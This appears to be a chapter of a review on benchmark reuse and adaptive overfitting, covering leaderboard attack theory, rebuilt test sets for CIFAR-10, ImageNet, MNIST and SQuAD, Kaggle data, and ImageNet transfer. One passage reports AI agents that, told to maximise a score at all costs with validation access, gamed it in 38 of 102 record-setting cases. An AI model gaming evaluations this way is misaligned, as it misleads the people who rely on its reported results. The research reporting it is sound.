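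The measured benefit of similarity between models is modest, however. The standard guarantee allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs before the risk that at least one score is off by more than a percentage point exceeds 5%. Similarity raises that number about fourfold. Because the error margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, the same similarity narrows the error margin by only a few percent if the number of models stays fixed. Mania and colleagues get a far larger benefit, enough for 100 million models, by assuming that some photographs are easy for every model and that models err independently on the others, which is only roughly true. Similarity could also help a lot when developers choose models adaptively, but only if the models they would have built after seeing other scores are similar too, which can't be checked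 because those models don't exist.

The attacker's possible gain also depends on the number of classes. On a yes/no item, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, so the attacker can benefit from reversing a sheet that scores below chance. With 1,000 possible labels, a wrong answer still leaves 999 others. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m equally likely classes, an attacker can gain at most about √(k/(mn)) over chance, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as k is below about n/m. Beyond that point, the limit is roughly one extra correct item per submission.

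Their own attack fell short of this limit, so it was unclear how much protection the extra classes gave. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, settled the question with an attack that reaches the limit up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest version, the attacker submits a sheet that gives label 1 for every item. If the sheet scores at least 1/m, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise switches every answer to label 2. The longer version applies a similar procedure within separate groups of items. The number of submissions needed to gain a given advantage in this range grows in proportion to the number of classes.

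An attacker can start from a good model instead of random guesses. Feldman and colleagues did this on ImageNet with a model that was right 75.1% of the time, using 5,200 submissions in each attack. They gained only 0.42 percentage points when they used the model's confidence in each label as a starting point. They gained 1.44 points by also concentrating on the 10,000 photographs where the model's confidence was lowest, and 3.0 points by then choosing only between the model's top two labels for each one. Having 1,000 classes therefore protects a benchmark less than it might seem to, because a good model rules out most of them. But the attack takes deliberate effort, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned developer is unlikely to carry it out by accident.

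These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of them. None of these papers measures how much each explanation contributed to any particular benchmark's good record.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

Blum and Hardt's explanation assumes a single ranking, and so a single record to beat. But language model evaluations often report separate scores for tasks such as mathematics, coding and translation, and users may weight them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies what happens when a leaderboard has to report the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

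Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that one model scores 10% on coding and 90% on mathematics, and a second scores 60% on both. The second sets a record if the two subjects count equally. A third model, with 90% on coding and 10% on mathematics, then sets a record if only coding counts. Records soon become rare under a single ranking, which protects the Ladder. But when there are many weightings, one submission after another can set a record under at least one of them, and each new record releases information about the test set.

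Allouah and Duchi call the greatest possible number of such successive records, each by at least a given margin, the frontier capacity. They prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. This leads to their main theorem, on how large a test set must be to support k adaptive submissions at a fixed accuracy and confidence:

- For any fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows as log k, as it does for a single ranking.
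- Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the necessary size grows as √k.

The √k rate also applies to answering k arbitrary adaptive questions about a test set with the best possible use of noise, so at that point tracking only the best scores no longer has an advantage. The necessary number of criteria need not be large, because a logarithm grows slowly. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the theorem leaves the constants open. The √k rate still applies if the leaderboard names only an approximately best model and publishes no scores.

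The theorem concerns the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also tried the attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They used two versions of HELM, a collection of tests on varied tasks; LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination; and the Open LLM Leaderboard, for models with downloadable weights. They split each benchmark's questions into three parts, one for choosing two language models with complementary strengths, one for the leaderboard, and one held out for the final check.

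The attacker then submitted 2,048 "routers" for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the other benchmarks. For each question, a router picked one of the two models at random to answer it. A final router sent each question to the model that most of the retained routers had chosen for it. This is the boosting attack with a choice between two models' answers instead of between yes and no.

Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. Under overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new record for the combined score. Under per-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless some earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table gives the score gap that one attack in ten exceeded. This gap is the largest difference during an attack, in percentage points, between the published best score and the best score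 on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that matches or beats every real model on the leaderboard questions but not on the held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Gap, overall feedback | Gap, per-task feedback | False winners, overall feedback | False winners, per-task feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.86 | 6.36 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.22 | 10.54 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
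| HELM Lite | 2.00 | 4.62 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.48 | 11.93 | 61.2% | 100% |

In 250 trials on each benchmark, no final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Per-task feedback produced more false winners than overall feedback in every comparison, with the largest gap on HELM Lite. Overall feedback still produced false winners in more than half of the trials on three of the four benchmarks, partly because it released every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with overall feedback but only to 66.8% with per-task feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but can also hide real improvements.

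Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development. Real developers don't submit 32,768 random routers, and their models may be too similar, or their use of the scores too limited, to produce results like these. But the reassuring record of older benchmarks comes largely from leaderboards with a single score, so it is weaker evidence about leaderboards with many scores. To measure how often the problem occurs in practice, researchers would have to trace which task scores guided later models and test whether the gains persist on new questions.

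## New test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other reused benchmarks

In 2019 and 2020, several research groups checked whether years of reuse had spoiled some well-known test sets. They collected or recovered new examples, ran existing models on them and compared the results with the old scores. Most scores fell, by between a fraction of a point and 15 points. But models that did better on the old examples almost always did better on the new ones too.

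### The rebuilt image benchmarks

Recht and colleagues went back to the original sources of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10's pictures came from Tiny Images, a much larger collection organised by keyword, and were labelled by paid students. Recht and colleagues used the same collection, matched the mix of keywords within each class, and had two graduate students on their team follow the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to pick out the photographs that showed each class.

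The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues kept them small because the makers of the original datasets might have left mostly harder images in each source.

The models spanned about a decade of research, from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 98% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and from 21% to 83% on the old ImageNet one. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Yet their order hardly changed, as these examples show:

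| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
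| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Straight lines fit the results well, with accuracies in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. For example, from cuda-convnet to the best CIFAR-10 model, accuracy rose by 9.9 points on the old images and 18 points on the new ones.

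### What overfitting would have looked like

Overfitting that grows over time should make gains shrink on new examples. If half of those 9.9 points had come from fitting the old test images, the gain on new images of equal difficulty would have been only about 5 points. A plot of new accuracy against old would have levelled off towards the right, and some highly ranked models would probably have fallen behind older ones.

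Recht and colleagues saw no such levelling off. CIFAR-10 had the steeper slope of the two benchmarks, although it should have been the more vulnerable one. Experiments on its small images need little compute, and researchers had probably tuned more models on it.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because harder images can steepen the line by themselves. Good models crowd together near 100% on an easy test and spread out on a harder one. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this effect. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the same normal distribution function as before. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

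accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, to every accuracy spreads out the scores crowded near 100%. On this scale, images that are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty lower every model's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than the true explanation, but they found that straight lines fit the transformed accuracies better than the raw ones.

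The published accuracies allow a rough check. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the summary, accuracy on the transformed scale drops by 0.42 to 0.47, with no clear trend from the weakest model to the strongest. A uniform drop of that size produces a raw slope of about 1.7 in this range of accuracies, so uniformly harder images could explain all of CIFAR-10's steep slope.

On ImageNet, the transformed drop is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet, a slight trend in the direction overfitting would produce. If overfitting caused all of that difference, it inflated PNASNet's old score by about one point of its 26-point gain over AlexNet. Slightly more variation in difficulty among the new images would have the same effect, so this is hardly evidence of overfitting. But there could still be about a point of overfitting, in addition to any constant amount shared by all the models.

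### Bias in the choice of ImageNet photographs

Recht and colleagues matched the new ImageNet photographs to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of annotators who pick a photograph as an example of its class. By this measure, the new set looked slightly easier, with an average of 73% against 71% for the old one. Engstrom and colleagues found that some of the new photographs matched the old ones only by luck, as in the example of the coins.

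Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new set had previously been slightly ahead. They also repeated the matching procedure on the original data with five annotators per photograph instead of ten. The average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noisy selection frequencies were causing the drop.

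They then estimated how accurate the models would have been on new photographs that matched the old ones. Reweighting the photographs by the new selection frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. These frequencies are still somewhat noisy with 40 annotators, and a standard statistical correction for the noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Their preferred method, which models the noise explicitly, gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

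Some of the remaining 3.6 points may be selection bias, because some annotators are stricter than others and the correction doesn't account for this. So 3.6 points is a rough upper estimate of the average overfitting in these models, unless the new photographs are easier in some other respect.

They calculate that the correction also lowers the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This removes the apparent extra gain on new images, but it isn't evidence of overfitting, since a slope of 1 is expected if the photographs are equally difficult and overfitting hasn't grown. With a slope of 0.92, the bottom of the interval, the 26-point gain since AlexNet would be 24 points on the new images.

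### The lost MNIST digits

The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the others were later lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the government handwriting collection behind MNIST by working out how MNIST's makers had cropped, resized and centred each digit. Testing on these digits is close to the ideal experiment, in which someone sets aside part of a test set for years.

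To check their reconstruction, they also rebuilt the 10,000 released digits, and models had nearly the same error rates on the rebuilt versions as on the originals. On the recovered digits, error rates were slightly higher:

| Model | Errors on the 10,000 released digits | Errors on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
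| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Yadav and Bottou interpret the increase as a real but mild effect of reuse, though some of it may have another cause. The nearest-neighbours method labels a digit by looking at the most similar training digits, and developers can tune little except how many to consult. It still made 0.24 points more errors on the recovered digits, which suggests that they are a little harder. The released digits were also not a random sample, since 48 Census Bureau employees, whose digits were unusually clean, wrote half of them.

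The models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason. For example, two classifiers might make 200 and 170 errors on the same 10,000 digits, with 160 of those errors in common. Because they share most of their errors, the random choice of test digits affects both similarly, and its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the second classifier is better, even after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons. The first classifier's own error rate is less certain. After correcting for only 50 experiments, its margin of error is half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between the two classifiers.

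### New questions for SQuAD

These results all came from images, so Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tried the same approach with language in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of text from the passage. Its usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

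Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the list SQuAD's makers had used, in versions from around the time of the original dataset. Crowdworkers wrote 7,938 questions under nearly the same instructions as before and for the same inflation-adjusted pay. The team then ran more than 100 leaderboard models exactly as their developers had submitted them.

The old and new scores differed by an average of 1.5 points. The slope of new scores against old was 0.92, so gains here shrank slightly on the new questions. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while BiDAF, an older model, lost only 0.7 points. Miller and colleagues still report no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the results lie close to a straight line instead of levelling off.

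Their human scores are better evidence. Members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their average score fell from 95.1 to 92.4, almost exactly as much as XLNet's. Leaderboard tuning can't explain the drop in human scores, so the new questions are probably harder to score highly on. With a sample of this size, the best models could still have overfit by about a point, but much more is unlikely.

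SQuAD has a public development set, with answers, that researchers use heavily when choosing models. Miller and colleagues also found that scores on this set closely matched scores on the hidden test set, except for three models whose developers had trained directly on the development set. Comparing scores on two sets can therefore reveal when a model has been heavily fitted to one of them.

Changing the source of the text affected scores far more than reusing the test set did. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on questions about New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people lost no more than about 3. So a reliable estimate of a model's population accuracy on Wikipedia questions was a poor estimate of its score on questions about product reviews.

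### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions largely avoid the problem of matching new examples to old ones, because Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Scores on the public part determine the leaderboard during the competition, while scores on the private part stay hidden until the end. Entrants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which are which, so the private part serves as a fresh test set.

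In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the average private score. It was lower than the private score about as often as it was higher, whereas overfitting would make it higher.

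Five competitions had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues treat them as outliers and found likely causes in how the organisers had set them up. One had a non-random split, another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had public or private parts of only 90 to 209 examples. Excluding the competition with the non-random split is clearly right, but theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, so leaving those out means the good result applies mainly to large ones. The exclusions have some support, because the gaps in these competitions narrowed among the very best submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

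They did find signs of mild overfitting in some large competitions. In one, where entrants predicted which insurance policy a customer would buy, public scores among the top tenth of submissions were about one point too high. A finer test compared each submission's gap with what a random split would produce. In the four competitions with the most submissions, unusually large gaps were most common among the top tenth and least common among teams' first attempts, as expected from adaptive overfitting. However, the test treats submissions as independent, which they are not, and with hundreds of thousands of examples it can detect gaps too small to matter.

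All 120 were classification competitions, in which models assign examples to categories. It is still unknown whether overfitting is worse in regression, where models predict a quantity such as a price. A few very inaccurate predictions can dominate a regression score, so researchers would need each submission's individual predictions to study overfitting there properly.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

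The replications cover only models from 2020 or earlier, none of which is a modern large language model. More recent evidence comes from controlled experiments on how people, and now AI agents, tune models.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, including CIFAR-10. For each architecture and each of 30 random splits of the data, they trained 30 versions with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. They then picked the best version twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The difference in test accuracy between the two picks measures how much a developer gains by tuning on the test set. If the validation and test sets are equally large, this difference also equals the overfitting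 gap on average.

On CIFAR-10, the difference was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same version. Across CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, the average difference was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. The rankings barely changed when every architecture had the same advantage. The experiment closely resembles one developer choosing from a short list, but it cannot show what happens over many rounds of adaptation because no score influenced which settings came next. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), an analysis of data from earlier tuning studies, similarly found no overfitting of this type in about 60% of searches, but some in the rest.

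In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, develop models for eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One agent ran many rounds of experiments, using validation scores to decide what to try next. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A summary this short can carry very little information about individual validation examples, yet with 32 tokens the second agent largely matched the first one's results. Most of the progress must therefore have come from strategies that also work on new data.

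The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new record, its result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. These gains disappeared when a second agent worked from the short summary. The good record of ordinary research therefore depends partly on what developers can see and what they are trying to do.

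This evidence applies only indirectly to current language models. Contamination can inflate their scores even without leaderboard feedback, and neither the old replications nor these experiments measure by how much.

### What follows for population accuracy

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes that benchmark results are typically valid as statistical estimates. The evidence supports this conclusion for rankings and for progress over time. On the large classification and question-answering benchmarks in these studies, and for models up to about 2020, a clearly higher score on the reused test set was good evidence of higher population accuracy, and most of the measured progress came from higher population accuracy.

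The evidence is less exact about any one model's accuracy. If the new examples were at least as hard as the old ones, overfitting inflated scores by an average of at most about 4 points (±1.5) on ImageNet and 1.5 points on SQuAD. On MNIST, it lowered the measured error of the models tested by at most about 0.4 points.

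## Whether ImageNet gains carry over to other image tasks

Few people need a program that sorts Flickr photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Developers have mostly used ImageNet scores to choose an architecture (the design of a neural network's layers and connections) for other tasks, such as identifying wild animals or grading medical images. This works only if architectures that do better on ImageNet also do better on those tasks. They usually do better on other photographs from the web. The link is much weaker on images that people collected for a practical purpose, and it sometimes disappears among the better models.

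### Evidence from other web photographs

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le compared 16 networks on 12 datasets other than ImageNet, including photographs of food, birds, cars, flowers and textures. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%.

They adapted each network to the new datasets in three ways. A network trained on ImageNet turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses these to choose a class. In the fixed-feature experiments, they replaced only the last layer with a simple classifier for the new classes. In fine-tuning, they continued training the whole ImageNet network on the new images. In training from scratch, they kept only the architecture and started from random values.

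The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. When models were trained from scratch, it was 0.55 overall and 0.86 on the larger datasets. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, it was 0.29 and not statistically significant.

Averaging over 12 datasets cancels out many of their quirks, so the correlation for a single dataset can be well below 0.99. The result also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used networks that other developers had published, the fixed-feature correlation was low and not significant. They traced this to four training choices, including label smoothing, which discourages a network from assigning any label a probability of 1. These choices changed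 ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed average accuracy on the new datasets by about as much as switching from the worst ImageNet network to the best. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

Sometimes the architecture was useful on a new dataset even though the features learned from ImageNet added little. On a dataset of 196 car models, the best of the 16 architectures was Inception v4, which reached 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. ImageNet has more car photographs than this dataset, but it sorts them into only ten broad classes, so a network can do well on it without learning to tell similar car models apart.

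In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested architectures on a dataset they deliberately made unlike ImageNet. It is the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but has none of the same classes. The pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. A program selected those whose captions best matched the definition of a class, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a network could identify which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

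Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, to recent designs such as ConvNeXt. They gave every architecture the same tuning budget and fixed the range of settings in advance, because researchers who know the expected ranking might otherwise keep adjusting the settings until it appears. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

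Accuracies were much lower on ImageNot (roughly 40% to 60%) than on ImageNet (57% to 85%), but relative gains were nearly the same. The best model's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets, and a line fitted to all the relative gains has a slope of 1.01.

How closely the gains match depends on the measure. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 28 points on ImageNet and about 20 on ImageNot. The error rate fell by about two thirds on ImageNet and one third on ImageNot, although ImageNot's many wrong labels probably account for some of that difference. The models rank the same on both datasets under either measure, which is good evidence that a very different set of web pictures would have favoured the same designs.

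### Six practical datasets

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 datasets in the earlier comparison came from the web, often through Flickr or Google searches. They chose six datasets of images collected for practical tasks, four of them from popular Kaggle competitions. They fine-tuned 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and searched extensively for each one's best settings.

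Over the whole range of ImageNet accuracy, better models tended to do better on these tasks too, but much of the trend came from the weakest models. The table gives the results for models above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points (out of 100) gained on the task for each point gained on ImageNet.

| Task | Classes | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling proteins in microscope images | 28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
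| Naming animals in camera-trap images | 15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease that can cause blindness | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A ten-point gain on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about three points on the protein-image task and a tenth of a point on the eye-image task.

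Leaving out the weaker models is enough to lower a correlation, because the remaining models differ less. But that can't explain the contrast with the earlier study, whose 16 networks were all above 70% too. Fang and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that study with their own methods and again found a strong correlation.

The melanoma result depends on the metric. The competition scored models by how reliably they rated malignant lesions as more suspicious than harmless ones. When Fang and colleagues used accuracy instead, they found a stronger link with ImageNet. But only 8.8% of the images show a melanoma, so a model that called every lesion harmless would be about 91% accurate. The competition's metric is closer to what a doctor would care about.

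### Whether the tasks had run out of room

A flat line can mean that the task is so easy that even mediocre models reach the highest score its images and labels allow. This probably happened with the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. These results provide almost no evidence about whether ImageNet gains carry over.

Kaggle's leaderboard shows whether higher scores were possible on the eye images. Entrants graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. The competition scored their agreement with clinicians using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If the 19 architectures had levelled off because the task left no room for improvement, no entrant should have scored much higher than those architectures did.

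The winning entry scored 0.936. It combined several models, which can raise a score even if no single model improves, but one of them, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 alone. Fang and colleagues' version of the same architecture scored 0.896, even with larger images, more training data and more data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Without these additions, their models scored at least 0.03 lower.

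There was room to improve on this task even without the 88,702 additional photographs that the winners used from an earlier competition, but choosing a better ImageNet architecture was a poor way to do it. Fang and colleagues found that stronger changes to the colours and geometry of the training pictures could by themselves account for a gain of 0.03. At a slope of 0.01, the whole range from 70% to 83% on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of only about 0.001. After the other improvements, ResNet-152, the better architecture on ImageNet, scored 0.890, while the smaller ResNet-50 scored 0.896.

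The evidence against a ceiling is weaker for cassava leaves. The winner of that competition reported similar scores for three quite different architectures (89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%), so single models might have been close to their limit, even though an ensemble reportedly reached 91.3%.

### Five hundred random architectures

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) studied 500 randomly generated architectures instead of famous ones. They chose architectures that needed similar amounts of computation and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They then calculated the rank correlation ρ between the architectures' errors on ImageNet and their errors on each of the other datasets. ρ is 1 if the architectures rank in the same order on both datasets, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and about 0 if the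 two orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Classes | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with an ImageNet subset that has a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects from a museum collection | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
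| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The concrete images were so easy that the architectures all scored about the same. On the power-line images, where a model has to decide whether a picture contains a power line, architectures with higher ImageNet scores tended to do worse. Choosing among these 500 designs by ImageNet score would on average have given a worse result than choosing at random.

The last column shows that the number of classes explains much of this. Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and retrained all 500 architectures. With two classes, an architecture's errors were practically unrelated to its errors on the full ImageNet, although the photographs came from the same collection. Cutting the number of images while keeping all 1,000 classes had a much smaller effect. Deep networks did badly on the power-line and scene images and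 also made more errors on the training images, so they had not simply overfitted the training data.

The 500 networks were small, needing about a thirtieth of the computation of a ResNet-152, and were trained only briefly on ImageNet. Longer training on CIFAR-10 lowered errors considerably but left the relationship with ImageNet much the same. Starting from ImageNet weights had a larger effect, greatly reducing errors on the scene and power-line images and raising both correlations. The power-line correlation still stayed near zero because hardly any errors remained. Developers who fine-tune, as most do when they have little data, would therefore see less of the reversal.

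### Why the studies disagree

Fang and colleagues think their results differ from the earlier ones mainly because the images come from different sources. Their six datasets are further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets are, by a standard measure of the distance between image collections. They suggest that a large enough model trained on enough web pictures will do well on almost any web dataset, but that this advantage doesn't extend to pictures of retinas.

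This can't be the whole explanation. The museum insect images did not come from a web search, yet they had by far the highest correlation across the 500 random architectures. Protein images had the steepest slope of the six practical datasets, although they look nothing like ImageNet photographs. The slope was almost flat for cassava leaves, which look fairly similar to ImageNet photographs. The protein and camera-trap datasets also have the most classes of the six, which fits what Tuggener and colleagues found, but with so few datasets this may be a coincidence. Fang and colleagues doubt that class count is decisive, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and still correlates strongly with ImageNet when they fine-tune.

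On CIFAR-10, Salaudeen and Hardt found that model rankings broadly matched ImageNet's even when the models were trained from scratch, but the 500 random architectures showed a slightly negative correlation between the two datasets. The choice of architectures probably explains the difference. The famous ones span a decade and differ greatly in size and design, so some are better than others at nearly any task with ordinary photographs. The random ones all need about the same amount of compute to run, and their remaining differences, such as depth versus width, help on some datasets and hurt on others.

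When the gains were made also matters. Fang and colleagues began with the possibility that early ImageNet advances were useful everywhere and later ones less so, and their flat lines above 70% support it for practical images. The later gains did carry over to web pictures, since recent architectures stayed at the top of the ImageNot ranking. The benefits of the later work therefore seem to have been narrower. Fang and colleagues leave open whether researchers over-optimised for ImageNet.

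Most of the alarming results about ImageNet concern absolute scores. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt collected new pictures by searching only their captions, and ImageNet models did much worse on them. They attribute this to ImageNet's makers selecting pictures partly by looking at them, which favoured simple, stereotypical examples. Salaudeen and Hardt cite a drop of 40–45% on ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

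In such tests, researchers apply a trained model directly to new pictures. The model can only choose among classes it already knows, so the new task is still quite close to ImageNet. All models tend to lose accuracy while the better ones stay ahead, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Retraining removes the restriction on classes, so researchers can try much more distant tasks. It also lets every model learn from the new data, which may even out the advantages some had at the start. A model can therefore lose 40 points in direct use and still be a real improvement on earlier models, and an architecture can score very well after retraining without being better than an older one.

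Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute error rates. This is right for the evidence they use, which comes largely from web pictures, but on images from practical tasks, the rankings of good models are unreliable too. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to the use of scores as measures of a model's capabilities.

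### Evidence from 2025

Recent models often learn from captioned or unlabelled pictures, and many developers still judge them by ImageNet accuracy. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 such models on nine ecology tasks, including identifying species in camera-trap images and plankton under a microscope. It kept each model's features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them for each task. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average score on these tasks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet.

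Stevens estimates how often the better of two models on ImageNet is the worse one on BioBench. His formula, (1 − ρ)/2, gives about 22% for all models and 30% for those above 75% accuracy on ImageNet. However, the formula is exact for Kendall's τ, a different rank correlation from ρ. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the same values of ρ imply about 31% and 36%. ImageNet is therefore a somewhat worse guide than he reports, though still better than choosing at random.

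The models DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but they averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on BioBench. BioCLIP 2, which is designed for biological images, matched DINOv2 on BioBench but scored only 80.0% on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet score and the highest BioBench average in Stevens's summary.

The lower correlation among the better models is weak evidence that ImageNet has become less informative over time. The correlation's 95% confidence interval, 0.15 to 0.65, includes the figure for all models, and a narrower range of scores would itself lower the correlation. Testing the models with fixed features also understates what they can do. None of the leading models scored above 9.2 at recognising individual beluga whales, while Stevens lists a specialised method at 66.5. Fine-tuning the models could change their ranking.

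On tasks less like classification, higher ImageNet accuracy can stop being an advantage. Developers can speed up the training of an image generator by teaching it to match the features of an existing vision model. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) reports that a small model with 24.1% accuracy on ImageNet was more useful for this than one with 82.8%. Features helped more when they better captured the spatial layout of a picture. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compares vision models with activity in primate brains. Similarity to the brain rose with ImageNet accuracy among less accurate models but fell among the most accurate ones.

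### Construct failure or too broad a claim

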